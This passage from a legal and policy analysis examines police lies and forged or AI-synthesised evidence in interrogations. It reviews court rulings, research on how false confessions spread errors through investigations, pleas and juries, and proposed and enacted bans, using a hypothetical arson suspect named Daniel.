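His confession did not match the evidence from the fire. He said he had poured petrol almost everywhere in the house, but investigators had found it in only a few places, and he left out the closet area where the fire had started. He described a 2.5-gallon can, but the one in the house held six gallons. When officers questioned his account of how he had got rid of the can, he changed it.

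In *Commonwealth vs. Valerio DiGiambattista* (2004), Massachusetts's highest court held that the defendant's confession should not have gone to the jury. The court kept the usual rule that a lie about evidence is one factor among others and rarely enough by itself to exclude a confession. But it was troubled by police combining false claims of seemingly "incontrovertible" evidence with hints of leniency. The court reasoned that an innocent person might rationally conclude that they would be wrongly convicted and confess to limit the damage.

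This reasoning applies even without a forged object. Sosman's examples are suspects who are told only that they appear on a surveillance tape or that police have found their DNA. The court considered how hopeless the evidence would make denial seem, whereas the Florida judges considered whether the police had manufactured something. Because nobody had recorded the interrogation, the court also announced that in future cases without a recording, a defendant could have the judge tell jurors to treat the alleged confession with great caution.

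*People v Thomas* shows how far police can go with spoken lies alone. In 2008, doctors in New York told police somebody had violently injured Adrian Thomas's four-month-old son. Officers questioned Thomas for about nine and a half hours over two sessions, between which he spent about 15 hours in a secure psychiatric unit because he had expressed suicidal thoughts. They falsely said his wife blamed him, and threatened to take her from the child's bedside and bring her in. They told him 21 times that his account could help save the baby, who was already brain dead when the second session began. They repeatedly assured him it had been an accident and he could go home afterwards.

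A sergeant told Thomas, "You better find that memory right now." The sergeant suggested that he had thrown the baby onto a mattress and told him how hard the impact must have been, and Thomas eventually demonstrated the throw with a clipboard. The defence argued that the child had died of an infection.

The New York Court of Appeals ruled that the only possible conclusion was that the police had overborne the father's will. Prosecutors had argued that appealing to his concern as a father would not make him confess falsely, but the judges replied that this did not matter if the statements were coerced. The most important lies were about what would happen to him, his wife and his child, which makes the case closer to *Lynumn* than to *Frazier*. The judges also mentioned a New York law that separately excludes confessions when a false statement by police creates a substantial risk of false self-incrimination.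 Unlike the due process test, that law deals with reliability directly.

### Whether forged evidence is only a lie in another form

The Nevada court is right that "Your semen was on the couch" means the same thing whether an officer says it or it appears on letterhead. But if the two forms are equally persuasive, that is as good a reason to exclude confessions that follow either one as to allow both. Jerome Skolnick and Richard Leo, whom the New Jersey judges cite, rejected Florida's distinction between spoken lies and forged documents and thought police should not lie about evidence in any form.

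The Florida District Court of Appeal said only that it "may well be" that an official-looking report impresses a suspect more than a claim does. Later experiments modestly support this. They suggest that recordings make people more likely to believe an accusation, but written or printed fakes have had mixed results. The judges gave more weight to three other considerations.

One of the judges' reasons was that a suspect knows the police will make claims to see how he reacts but does not imagine that they would manufacture evidence against him. No survey supported this in 1989. If Logan is right that many people think police can't lie about evidence, then many suspects don't expect spoken lies either, and spoken lies and forged evidence differ less in this respect than the judges supposed.

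Synthetic recordings both weaken and strengthen this argument. More suspects now know that anyone can fake a video, but a clip that supposedly came from a shop doesn't look like something the police made. If courts openly approved of police deepfakes, suspects would gradually learn to expect them, and Florida's reason for forbidding them would weaken.

The judges also worried that a forged document, unlike a spoken lie, can sit in a file for years after the interview, while the people who made it leave, die or forget. Staff make copies, and a newspaper may obtain one under public records law. Under Florida's evidence rules, a report that seemed to come from a state agency didn't even need a witness to vouch for it. Shearing replied that the rules of evidence exist to keep false documents out, but the forged certificate that misled a Virginia Beach prosecutor and judge in 2020 is good evidence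 that they don't always succeed. The Norfolk police in Arthur's case had at least kept their forgeries in a separate file.

Nevada's judges also argued over a federal drug case, *United States v. Khoury*. Agents had planted a fictitious report, with invented agents and an invented informant, in their own computer network to catch whoever was leaking from it. The defendants sought a new trial because prosecutors had not given them the report, which seemed to help their defense. An appeals court sent the matter back for a hearing because the government had explained the ruse only through unsworn statements. Shearing took this as proof that courts can sort out real documents from fake ones, while the dissenters took it as proof that forgeries do spread beyond their intended use.

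This danger is mostly greater with a synthetic recording, because anyone can copy a digital file perfectly and no laboratory's records would expose it as fake. It is smaller in one respect, because a clip from a shop lacks a state agency's authority, and prosecutors would normally need somebody to testify about where it came from. Police could label the file as fake, but a label is easily lost when someone copies or re-records the clip.

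Deleting the clip would create a different problem, because a judge needs to see it to decide whether it overbore Daniel's will. But if the police keep it, it may leak. Prosecutors might also play it to the jury to show that he confessed voluntarily, as they did with Patton's tape, and jurors would then watch fake footage of Daniel carrying a petrol can up the drive. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, about half of the people warned that a video was a deepfake still relied on it.

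This argument explains why police shouldn't forge evidence, but not why a court should exclude a confession when the forgery never left the interrogation room. In that case, exclusion makes sense only as a deterrent or because the forgery made the confession less voluntary, which is the point in dispute.

The judges' remaining concern was that approving forged reports would reduce respect for the police and might lead to forged warrants and court orders. The Court of Appeals of Virginia answered this by citing one of its own earlier cases, which said that police lies may well reduce public respect, but that this is not the basis for deciding whether a particular confession was involuntary. This seems correct as a matter of doctrine, because loss of respect bears on a separate principle, which the Florida judges also cited, that the government can't convict people through outrageous conduct.

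Forged warrants are no more serious a worry than they were in 1989, since a word processor is enough to make one. The worry about trust has grown, though, because prosecutors depend on genuine footage from shops, phones and body cameras, and Logan warns that jurors may doubt that footage if courts condone deepfakes in interrogations.

### Daniel's video under each approach

Suppose the detective skips the forged laboratory report and instead tells Daniel that the footage has arrived, plays the synthetic video, and asks whether he wanted to hurt somebody or things just got out of hand. Daniel, who is 22 and has heard his rights, confesses an hour later. No court has ruled on these facts, so the results below are predictions.

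| Approach | What the judge would mainly decide | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia (*Arthur*) | Whether the video and everything else together overbore his will | Confession admitted |
| Nevada (*Bessey*) | Whether this deception was likely to produce a false confession | Admitted on the 1996 reasoning, but open to challenge |
| Florida (*Cayward*) | Whether police manufactured the evidence they showed him | Confession excluded |
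| New Jersey (*Patton*) | Whether police manufactured the evidence they showed him | Confession excluded |
| Massachusetts (*DiGiambattista*) | Whether seemingly irrefutable evidence came with implied leniency | Probably excluded |
| New York (*Thomas*) | Whether the lies together left him a free choice | Uncertain |

The New Jersey prediction is the safest because the tape in Patton was already a staged recording. In Florida, a prosecutor could argue that the judges were concerned with official paperwork, and that a shop's video clip is different. That argument would probably fail because the opinion refers to "tangible documentation or physical evidence", although a video file on a tablet is not obviously either.

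New research could matter most in Nevada. A judge there who took the court's question seriously would have to consider 30 years of experiments in which false evidence led innocent people to confess. Prosecutors could fairly reply that none of those experiments used a synthetic video or an accusation as serious as arson.

The approaches also differ when the detective never makes a video. If he holds up a blank memory stick and says it shows Daniel at the garage, the Florida and New Jersey rule would not protect Daniel. The Nevada dissenters, who wanted that rule, said police could go on using props this way. In Massachusetts, the blank stick would count against the police almost as much as the fake footage, because Daniel would think his position just as hopeless. A rule that covers only forged items could therefore lead detectives to describe nonexistent videos instead of making fake ones.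 That would be an improvement if the recording is what makes people doubt their memory, but it would do little for someone who confesses because he expects to lose at trial.

No court appears to have ruled on AI-made evidence in an interrogation as of late 2026, and there is no confirmed case of police using it. Healy offers three hypothetical cases that show what a first ruling might involve. In one, police alter the recording of a conspirator's interview so that he names the other conspirator as the gunman. In another, they change a child's recorded words so that he seems to say his father kept hitting his mother. In the third, they show a man who was too drunk to remember the evening a fake video of himself killing someone in a bar.

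Existing law would distinguish between these cases more than Healy does. The altered interview is the same lie as in *Frazier*, now backed by a recording, so a judge outside Florida and New Jersey could easily allow it. The child's voice puts pressure on a parent, which has troubled courts since *Lynumn*, but in Nevada it would still count as an intrinsic lie because it concerns the alleged assault. The video of the drunk man is the most likely to produce a false belief, and his confession may also be the hardest to exclude under a test based on coercion, since he could give it calmly and sincerely.

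Healy thinks a court's ruling on a deepfake used in an interrogation will depend on whether it sees the deepfake as a better lie or as a psychologically coercive tool. Healy argues firmly that a deepfake is coercive, comparing a spoken claim about an accomplice to hearsay, which is weaker evidence than a recording.

Courts may not publish a ruling on AI-fabricated evidence until long after police first use it in an interrogation. Trial judges' suppression rulings often go unreported, and appeals courts usually consider the question only if a defendant who lost the suppression motion continues to contest the ruling. A defendant who pleads guilty generally gives up the right to challenge the confession.

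## What happens to a case after a false confession

If Daniel signs a statement late at night and takes it back the next morning, the police could still discover that it is false. The shop may have real footage, and whoever lit the fire may have left traces. But his confession will affect which evidence people look for and how they interpret it.

A mistake at one stage of a case makes mistakes at the next more likely, and the later mistakes can look like independent confirmation of the first. Kyle Scherr, Allison Redlich and Saul Kassin call this process cumulative disadvantage. Gudjonsson lists the five stages of their framework: the interview before custody, the interrogation, the investigation that follows, the guilty plea or trial, and the appeals.

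### Investigators, witnesses and examiners

Police often close an investigation once somebody confesses, although the Reid manual warned against this as early as 1962. Kassin and colleagues describe the case of Barry Laughman, who falsely confessed to a murder in Pennsylvania. Two witnesses told police they had seen the victim alive after the supposed time of the killing, and officers sent them home. When Laughman's blood type didn't match the evidence, the state's forensic chemist explained the mismatch away.

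Detectives are also poor at recognising false confessions. Kassin's team filmed prisoners confessing to their own crimes and to crimes they had not committed. Catlin and colleagues report that police officers were no better than students at telling the true confessions from the false ones, though they were more confident. The prisoners made up their false confessions without being interrogated. False confessions from real interrogations are probably harder to spot because they are full of details from the police.

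A confession can also lead alibi witnesses to stop vouching for a suspect. In an experiment that Kassin and colleagues describe, an experimenter accused a confederate of stealing money from the next office at a time when she had been in the same room as the participant. Of the participants who heard that she denied it, 95% continued to vouch for her, compared with 45% of those who heard that she had admitted it but refused to sign a confession. A friend who had spent the evening with Daniel might start to doubt his own memory after hearing that Daniel had confessed, even if he never saw the video.

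A confession can also change eyewitnesses' minds. Hasel and Kassin staged a theft and asked witnesses to pick the thief from photographs that didn't include him. A week later, they told some of the witnesses that another person in the photographs had confessed. Many confidently switched to that person.

The evidence on forensic examiners is more limited. Lay volunteers were more likely to judge wrongly that two handwriting samples came from the same person if they had heard that the suspect had confessed and then retracted the confession. In another study, five fingerprint experts unknowingly re-examined prints from their own old cases, some with a note that the suspect had confessed or was in custody. This misleading information changed 17% of the judgments they had previously got right. That is only a handful of judgments, but the result is consistent with an Israeli study in which police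 polygraph examiners saw more deception in charts when they believed the suspect had confessed.

Real cases show the same pattern. Among the Innocence Project's DNA exonerations, Kassin's team found more than one kind of faulty evidence in 78% of the false-confession cases, a significantly higher share than in the other cases. When a case had several errors, the confession had usually come first. This is consistent with confessions corrupting other evidence, but police may also push hardest for a confession in cases they are already handling badly. Kassin co-wrote several of these studies and the review that collects them, so replications by independent researchers would be valuable.

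An example with invented numbers shows why this misleads a jury. Suppose a juror initially thinks there is a 20% chance that Daniel set the fire, and that a guilty man is five times as likely to confess as an innocent one. Daniel's confession raises the odds of guilt from 1:4 to 5:4, a probability of about 56%. The juror then hears that a fire examiner thinks the burn pattern fits the confession, and that Daniel's friend no longer vouches for him. If she treats these as independent evidence that triples and then doubles the odds, she reaches 30:4, or about 88%. But if the examiner and the friend changed their minds only because Daniel had confessed, they have told her nothing new, and she should still be at 56%.

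### Guilty pleas

About 97% of American convictions come from guilty pleas rather than trials, according to Kassin and colleagues, and a confession makes defendants more likely to plead guilty because conviction at trial seems more likely.

Hellgren and Kassin gave practising defence lawyers a hypothetical case with weak evidence and asked whether they would advise the client to accept a plea offer.

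| What the lawyers read | Advised accepting the plea |
|---|---|
| No confession | 3% |
| Confession, which the judge had excluded | 10% |
| Confession, which the judge had admitted | 39% |

The judge's ruling on Daniel's confession could therefore decide whether the case goes to trial. Most lawyers advised against the plea even when the judge had admitted the confession, but a real client facing years in prison may be less willing to risk a trial than a lawyer reading about a fictional client.

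About 70% of suspects who had denied everything to the police later pleaded guilty, compared with 97% to 100% of those who had confessed partly or fully. The researchers presumed that these defendants were guilty, so we can learn little from the figures about innocent people. Exonerations are more informative. Among people cleared by DNA, the defendant or a co-defendant had falsely confessed in 60% of the cases that ended in a guilty plea and 24% of those that went to trial, an odds ratio of about 4.75. Redlich and colleagues found a similar ratio, 4.28, in the National Registry of Exonerations after controlling for more than ten other factors.

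Defendants may also plead guilty before they know what evidence the prosecution has. Joseph Buffey was 19 when he confessed to a sexual assault and robbery in West Virginia. The prosecutor made him a plea offer with a time limit and didn't disclose DNA results that excluded him. Buffey's lawyer, unaware of the results, advised him to accept. The state's highest court let Buffey withdraw the plea in 2015, and West Virginia became one of the few states that require prosecutors to disclose evidence of innocence at the plea stage.

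A lawyer could give Daniel the same bad advice if nobody has told her the video is fake. If Daniel has come to believe the video, he won't tell her.

### How jurors weigh a confession

When a case does go to trial, jurors give a confession weight even if they disapprove of how the police got it. Kassin and Sukel had mock jurors read one of three versions of a murder trial. In one, the suspect confessed as soon as the police questioned him; in another, he confessed after a detective interrogated him aggressively and displayed a gun; and the third had no confession. Jurors who read about the gun judged the confession involuntary and said it hadn't influenced them, but they still convicted more often than those whose version had no confession. Telling jurors to disregard a coerced confession didn't remove the effect.

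In 2024, Mindthoff and colleagues combined 83 independent samples from research on how confessions affect jurors. Coerced confessions influenced jurors less than uncoerced ones, but jurors still convicted more often with a coerced confession than with none.

Judges seem to have the same difficulty. In an experiment by Wallace and Kassin with 132 experienced judges, most of those who read about a high-pressure interrogation said the confession was coerced and inadmissible, but it still substantially increased their guilty verdicts. This matters most in a trial without a jury, where the judge who excludes a confession may also decide the verdict.

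In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), the US Supreme Court ruled that wrongly admitting a coerced confession can be a "harmless error", which means an appeals court can uphold a conviction if the mistake made no difference to the result. Forrest and Woody (2010) point out in *Police Deception during Interrogation and Its Surprising Influence on Jurors' Perceptions* that this assumes jurors can recognise and reject a coerced confession.

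### When jurors learn about the lie

Forrest and Woody tested whether a defendant benefits when jurors know that the police lied about evidence. They gave 387 people a summary of a murder trial in which the defendant had confessed although the police had no evidence against him. Some participants also read an interrogation transcript, condensed from a real one, in which detectives falsely claimed to have a witness or video, to have scientific evidence, or to see signs of guilt in the suspect's behaviour. Others read a version without this false-evidence ploy. Some in each group also read testimony from an expert on false confessions.

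Participants who read about a ploy rated the interrogation as more coercive and more deceptive. They recommended lighter sentences, but they were only slightly less likely to convict, and that difference wasn't statistically reliable. They seem to have thought that the police had treated the defendant badly without concluding that he might be innocent. The researchers analysed only the 361 people who correctly remembered whether there had been a ploy, and a real jury could easily include people who misremember this.

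The expert testimony affected participants more than the police lie did. Those who read it convicted less often and thought the defendant less guilty, whether or not the police had used a ploy. Woody, Forrest and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of false-evidence ploys and expert testimony on jurors, juries, and judges*, found that the testimony also made deliberating juries and sitting judges less likely to convict. Everybody recognised the deception, but it didn't change their verdicts. The testimony made them more sceptical in general without making them more sensitive to police deception. An expert might save Daniel, but would presumably also help a guilty defendant to whom the police had told the truth.

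Interrogation trainers distinguish between a bluff and a lie, but *Comparing the effects of explicit and implicit false-evidence ploys* (Woody, Forrest and Yendra, 2013) found that mock jurors rated the two as about equally coercive and deceptive, and neither changed verdicts or sentences. *False-Evidence Ploys and Interrogations* (Forrest, Stastny and colleagues, 2012) found that participants thought the ploys more justified when they were told that the confession was true. A jury that believes the defendant is guilty may therefore see a fake video as good detective work.

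These attitudes may be changing. *When innocent confess*, by Russano, Stocks and colleagues, cites recent studies suggesting that jurors are more likely than they once were to accept that false confessions happen. In Forrest and Woody's sample, 87% thought that other people might confess falsely and 32% thought that they might do so themselves. A later, larger study by the same group found that believing others might confess falsely was the better predictor of acquittal.

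Forrest and Woody's jurors read about spoken claims but saw no forged evidence. Jurors who saw Daniel's forged video might be angrier with the police than jurors who only heard about a lie, but they would also have seen him appear to carry the can.

### Why a false confession can contain the right details

George Whitmore, a 19-year-old Black man, signed a 61-page confession in New York after 26 hours of unrecorded questioning about the murders of two young women. The confession contained accurate details that the public didn't know. On the day of the murders, he was in New Jersey, watching Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech on television.

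Kassin and colleagues report that the legal scholar Brandon Garrett examined 66 false confessions exposed by DNA and found accurate, non-public facts in 62 of them (94%). Some suspects had heard the facts from witnesses or the news. Others had learned them from detectives, which is called contamination. Detectives can do this deliberately, but a detective who is sure that the suspect already knows the facts can also accidentally reveal them by asking a leading question, showing him a photograph or driving him to the scene.

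Officers rarely notice or admit that they have given a suspect details of the crime. In an earlier count by Garrett, which Gudjonsson cites, investigators in 38 of 40 cases claimed that they had avoided leading questions and that the suspect had volunteered key details. Iceland's Supreme Court gave weight to a witness's knowledge of the flat where a murder had supposedly taken place, without mentioning that the police had taken him there first.

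Contamination can also keep a prisoner from getting the DNA test that would expose the mistake. A Pennsylvania court refused Bruce Godschalk DNA testing because his confession contained nonpublic details of two rapes. When he eventually got the tests, they excluded him, but the district attorney at first insisted the results must be wrong because he trusted his detective and the taped confession. Godschalk had spent 15 years in prison.

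A fake video based on police photographs could contaminate a confession in the same way. Suppose it shows Daniel leaving the can by the side door, where the fire really started, and the forger happens to put the can in Daniel's left hand. Both details may turn up in Daniel's statement. His mention of the side door will look like guilty knowledge. The left hand is a sign that he got his story from the video, but only to somebody who knows the video is fake. Anyone who thinks it is real will trust both the footage and the confession more because they agree on a small detail.

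The best check on a confession is whether the suspect can supply facts that the police don't yet have and can then confirm, such as where he bought the petrol used in an arson. Gudjonsson regards such details as the most credible kind of special knowledge. A detective who has already shown the suspect a film of the crime has fewer such questions left to ask.

### When the fake gets into the file

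Forrest and Woody warn that one harm of using false evidence is that a forgery may later pass as genuine. The Florida judges in *Cayward* feared this, and it happened in Virginia Beach.

A synthetic clip could get into Daniel's file in several ways. An officer might copy it into the evidence system with the rest of the tablet's contents, or a prosecutor might receive it in a folder named "garage footage". Somebody might also write in a case summary that the suspect appears on camera, and other people will rely on the summary without opening the clip.

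The fake can also reach court by a less obvious route, the video of the interrogation. The video is the best record of what the police did to Daniel, but it may also preserve the fake in a form that looks trustworthy. It would show a detective playing a clip on a tablet and saying that it came from the shop, while Daniel stares at it. All of that happened, so a technician who checks the video for editing will correctly find none. Nobody on the recording calls the clip a fake, because that would defeat the ploy. Filming the tablet from across the room also blurs small visual flaws that might have exposed the clip, and loses any information stored in the original file. A judge could watch the whole interview and conclude that the police had footage of the crime.

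Visible labels don't solve this, because Daniel would see them on the picture. An invisible watermark, a signal hidden in the image that software can detect, might survive some copying, but it helps only if somebody looks for it. The review *AI-generated media and the erosion of trust in legal settings* (2025) concludes that watermarks and authentication procedures offer only partial relief.

A police force that made such clips would therefore need a written record separate from the clip. Before the interview, an officer would have to note who made the clip, with what tool and from which photographs, and enter a hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters it. The hash would identify exact copies but not a copy filmed off a screen. The force would have to store the original apart from real evidence, log who opened it, and keep it until the last appeal, because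 the defence can't show that Daniel's left-handed story came from the clip if the police have deleted it.

Disclosure would have to come early to be useful. The prosecutor needs to know before deciding whether to charge Daniel, and his lawyer needs to know before advising him on a plea. Fire examiners and witnesses shouldn't see the clip at all. Every copy of the interrogation video and its transcript would need a note at the point where the clip appears, since people often pass on excerpts without the covering letter.

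The simplest safeguard would be for the detective to say on camera, before the interview ends, that the clip was fake, so that the recording of the deception also includes the explanation. But this would give Daniel an immediate reason to take back his confession, so few detectives are likely to do it unless a rule requires it.

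## Bans, limits and other ways to question suspects

In most American states, the detective who plays Daniel a fake video breaks no clear rule. Daniel's lawyer can argue that the video made the confession involuntary, but only after Daniel has confessed. Reformers want rules set in advance for what detectives may do, but they disagree about how much to forbid. The table shows how the main options would apply to the four things the detective did.

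| Rule | Bluff: a colleague is collecting the footage | Spoken lie: the footage shows you | Forged laboratory report | Synthetic video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A judge weighs everything afterwards | Usually allowed | Usually allowed | Depends on the state | Untested |
| Ban on AI-made evidence | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if nobody used AI | Forbidden |
| Ban on all forged evidence | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
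| Ban on lies about evidence | Allowed if true | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

### Leaving it to judges

The voluntariness test lets a judge account for differences between suspects. A lie that would break an exhausted teenager may have no effect on a man with ten arrests. Connecticut's prosecutors made this kind of argument in 2014 against a bill that would have presumed coercion whenever police knowingly presented false evidence, and the bill failed. In 2019 Vermont's Supreme Court upheld a confession that followed a false claim about DNA, partly because the detectives had not promised leniency. John E. Reid and Associates' *Reid Policy on the Use of Deception During an Interrogation* collects that ruling and several like it.

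When judges review forgeries case by case, a detective can't know in advance whether a judge will accept a particular one. Logan argues that a ban would give police a clear rule and spare judges from applying a notoriously vague test to each new deepfake.

Kentucky's Supreme Court took a middle position in *Gray v. Commonwealth* (2016). When police use a forged document, Kentucky judges presume that the tactic was unconstitutional unless the prosecution shows that the document neither overwhelmed the suspect's will nor played a critical part in the confession. Logan thinks such adjustments fall short. They also don't help defendants who plead guilty without contesting their confessions.

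### Banning only what police fabricate

Several legal scholars, including Logan, want rules aimed specifically at AI-fabricated evidence. Brickey favors state-by-state legislation as the most effective route. Healy would make any confession that police obtain with a deepfake automatically involuntary under the law, whatever the other circumstances and whether or not the confession was true. Other scholars proposed the same rule in 2025. They also worried about software that could analyze a suspect's face and voice during questioning and suggest what the interrogator should try next.

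Healy is unusual in offering specific wording. One draft would add the words "the use of artificial intelligence during any interrogation is strictly prohibited" to the federal statute on confessions. Another would add the use of AI to New York's list of things that make a statement involuntary. Healy also drafted a policy that a district attorney could adopt without legislation. Under it, prosecutors would not use a confession "produced by means of artificial intelligence", even to contradict the defendant's testimony, and would disclose it to the defence and preserve the records. Healy admits that the office would have to enforce the policy on itself.

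The federal draft is too broad because it would forbid AI software that transcribes an interview or interprets for a suspect who speaks little English. It is also too narrow, because it would not cover the staged tape that Camden police played to Ronald Patton or a clip doctored by hand. A ban on showing a suspect any item that police know to be false would avoid both problems. It also has better evidence behind it, because the experiments in which fakes strengthened false beliefs used hand-edited video, and nobody has shown that an AI-made clip of the same scene does more harm. Under such a ban, nobody would need to argue about whether a clip was made with AI.

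Even that rule would miss the risk that an officer shows a suspect fabricated detail without knowing it. Suppose the shop's real footage shows a blurred man, and an officer sharpens his face with a generative program. The program fills in details that the camera never recorded, and those details may be what makes the face look like Daniel's. An officer who plays this clip and believes it hasn't lied. To cover this case, a rule would have to forbid generated detail in anything shown to a suspect, or at least require officers to show the original beside it.

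A rule about interrogations can also allow other police uses of deepfakes, some of which could be responsible. Meinen and colleagues discussed cloning a voice or face to infiltrate a criminal network. An officer with a judge's approval might use an arrested dealer's cloned voice to arrange a delivery. The dealer's associates are free to hang up or call somebody else, and the delivery produces drugs and people that police can identify without relying on anyone's memory. Daniel, by contrast, can't leave the room, and the detective wants only a confession from him. Police might also use the technology to disguise a frightened witness's face while keeping her expressions. These uses still carry risks, including making people distrust genuine recordings, but the research on false confessions gives little reason to oppose them.

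Healy's rule of involuntariness can exclude a confession only when the defendant contests it. A ban on using fabricated evidence, which a police department can enforce through discipline, could also protect people who plead guilty, provided somebody discovers the violation.

### Laws that protect children

Legislatures have done the most to protect minors. KBIA's *It's legal for police to use deception in interrogations* (2024) counted ten states that had recently passed laws effectively banning police from lying to juveniles under interrogation. States with such laws now include California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Illinois, Indiana, Nevada, Oregon, Utah and Virginia.

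The state laws differ in what they forbid and whom they protect. Oregon's covers "deceit, trickery or artifice, or any other misleading interrogation technique", while most of the others concentrate on false claims about evidence and unauthorised hints of leniency. California's also covers psychologically manipulative tactics. The Innocence Project's *Deception in Juvenile Interrogations in California* lists minimisation and questions with two incriminating answers among these tactics. Illinois also protects people of any age with a severe or profound intellectual disability.

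The state laws differ more in what happens to the confession. Delaware makes it inadmissible. Judges in Illinois presume it inadmissible unless the state shows that it was more likely than not voluntary. The Innocence Project's *Deception in Juvenile Interrogations in Colorado* and *Deception in Juvenile Interrogations in Nevada* describe the same rule in those states. The presumption may lead a judge to take the lie more seriously, but it doesn't require the prosecution to prove more, because the US Constitution already requires at least this much proof for any confession that a defendant contests. Oregon does require more. The Innocence Project's *Deception in Juvenile Interrogations in Oregon* explains that the state needs clear and convincing evidence that the statement was voluntary and that the child did not make it in response to the false information.

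Virginia's law is the one that mentions AI. *Custodial interrogation of a child; parental notification and contact; inadmissibility of statement*, in the Code of Virginia, bars officers from knowingly and intentionally making a false statement about any known material fact, "including by use of inauthentic replica documents", to get a child's cooperation, confession or conviction. It defines these as "any documents, including computer-generated documents, created by any means, including artificial intelligence", that an officer or an officer's agent made and that either contain a false statement, signature, seal, letterhead or contact details, or materially misrepresent a fact.

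It is unclear whether a synthetic video counts as a "document" in this sense. A prosecutor could argue that seals and letterheads are features of paper documents, and that "replica" suggests a copy of something real, such as a laboratory certificate. A child's lawyer could answer that the legislature wrote "by any means", and that a fabricated video showing a boy at a fire when he wasn't there misrepresents a fact.

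The answer may matter less than it seems, because replica documents are only one example of the false statements that the law forbids. A detective who plays the clip and says it came from the shop has made a false statement, however a judge classifies the clip. If he plays it without comment, the lawyer would have to argue that showing the clip is itself a statement. The law supports this argument because it treats using a fake document as a way of making a false statement.

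Virginia's remedy is weaker than its ban, because a judge can still admit the child's confession if the prosecution shows that it was more likely than not knowing, intelligent and voluntary. Prosecutors already had to show something close to that before the ban.

Many of these laws apply only to custodial interrogation, when a person isn't free to leave. Paul Cayward, Kevin Bessey and Valerio DiGiambattista all went to be questioned voluntarily, so a child in the same position might get no protection. The age limit is also hard to defend scientifically. Kassin and colleagues report that decision making in emotionally charged situations continues to develop into the early 20s, and quote the National Academies' view that a line at 18 would be "developmentally arbitrary". Laws like these would have covered Michael Crowe, who was 14, and Martin Tankleff, who was 17, but not Peter Reilly, who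 was 18.

Police can also deceive suspects through undercover agents. In a 2026 California case, *People v. Zapata*, officers falsely told an adult suspect that a witness had identified him, then put him in a holding cell with undercover agents, to whom he confessed. An appeals court reversed the conviction. In September, California passed a law barring undercover questioning of anyone in custody who was under 18 at the time of the crime and is still under 26, except when there is an imminent threat to life (CalMatters, *AB 1905*, 2026). The law applies to statements from January 2027. Mihalovich (2026) reports in *New California law restricts undercover police operations targeting youth* that the state's Supreme Court is also scrutinizing these operations. Undercover operations matter because an agent can vouch for the police, as Roman Zadorov's undercover cellmate did by assuring him that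 police don't invent evidence.

### Bills that would protect adults

No state appears to have a general ban on police lying to adults about evidence, although courts in a few states have moved toward one. Montana's Supreme Court condemned such lies in 1979, and Hawaii's held in 2020 that a false claim of incontrovertible evidence, in that case DNA, was coercive.

Virginia came closest to a law specifically protecting adults from forged documents. Days after the attorney general announced the Virginia Beach findings, a delegate introduced *Custodial interrogations; inauthentic replica documents prohibited* (2022) in the Virginia General Assembly. The bill would have barred officers from using such documents to secure cooperation or a confession from "any person" in custody. Its definition of these documents is almost the same as the one in the children's law but does not mention AI. It had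 no rule on how a judge should treat a confession obtained with one. The bill died in committee less than four weeks later, on 15 February 2022.

The Minnesota Senate's *S.F. No. 2495* (2023) was the strictest bill. It would have made a statement by anyone in custody inadmissible if an officer had knowingly communicated false facts about evidence, misrepresented the accuracy of facts or hinted at leniency without authority. Proving that the statement was voluntary would not have made it admissible. A committee recommended the bill in March 2023, and again with amendments in March 2024. No ban covering all ages seems to have followed.

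An Illinois bill would extend to everyone the presumption that now protects minors. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB2596* (2025), the House sent the bill to its criminal law committee in March 2025, returned it to the Rules Committee later that month, and assigned it to the criminal law committee again in February 2026. Legilist's *HB 2596* (2025) shows it back in the Rules Committee on 27 March 2026. The bill will die unless it passes before the current legislature ends in January 2027.

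Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 1138* (2025) proposed a stronger presumption, which prosecutors could defeat only with clear and convincing evidence that the statement was voluntary and not a response to the deception. The presumption would have covered any questioning in which a reasonable person would feel in legal jeopardy, so a suspect who came in voluntarily could have relied on it. The bill also included officer training in the methods meant to replace deception. A Missouri bill from January 2026, summarised in BillTrack50's *HB2789* (2026), would presume a statement involuntary if officers intentionally used false information to get it from someone under arrest.

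Police departments can also set their own limits, but few have. A study of written policies in the 50 largest American cities found that 16% limited false-evidence ploys, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Ahead of Wrongful Conviction Day, New Report Examines Police Interrogation Policies Nationwide* (October 2026). This is only a rough guide to practice, because a department may restrain its detectives without a written rule or have a rule that nobody follows.

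### The case for letting detectives lie

Guilty people lie to the police, and some crimes leave almost no evidence beyond the accounts of the people involved. In many child abuse cases the only witnesses are the abuser and the child. A confession can spare the child from testifying, and in other cases it may lead police to a body or clear someone else. The law lets undercover officers deceive people for months. The legal scholar Laurie Magid argued in 2001 that nearly all successful interrogations involve some deception, and that courts should forbid only deception that creates an unreasonable risk that an innocent person will confess.

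Another argument is that lies about evidence mostly work on the guilty. A burglar who is told that police found his fingerprint may remember taking off a glove. An innocent man has no such memory, so he should conclude that the police are mistaken or lying.

John E. Reid and Associates add that other tactics cause the harm blamed on lies about evidence. They cite the researcher J. Pete Blair, who examined the first 110 DNA exonerations and found no false confession by a cognitively normal person without coercion such as violence, explicit threats or promises, the denial of food or sleep, or extremely long questioning. A federal court said that calling the experiments' value "limited" was an understatement, since they involved neither police nor a serious penalty. Even Kassin has urged caution in generalising from the laboratory.

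Neither case histories nor experiments can show how often a lie about evidence makes innocent suspects confess to serious crimes. But Blair's cases don't rule out the lie as a cause, since it could have contributed to a confession that also followed twelve hours without sleep. In most of the experiments, false evidence increased false confessions even without violence or hours of questioning.

In *False Confessions* (2026), John E. Reid and Associates lists causes of false confessions that others have identified and says that every one violates the firm's core principles. That may be true, but detectives who learned to assert guilt and cut off denials may remember that part of the training better than the cautions.

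The most important disagreement is about whether lying gets more guilty people to confess. Suppose that police question 100 suspects, 80 of them guilty, and that 2% of the innocent would confess without a lie. In the experiments, lying multiplied the odds of a false confession by about three on average. That would raise the rate to nearly 6%, adding about 0.75 false confessions among the 20 innocent suspects. If the lie also raised the confession rate among the guilty from 50% to 55%, police would gain four true confessions, more than five for each additional false one. Some people would accept that tradeoff. If the lie had no effect on the guilty, it would add false confessions without adding any true ones.

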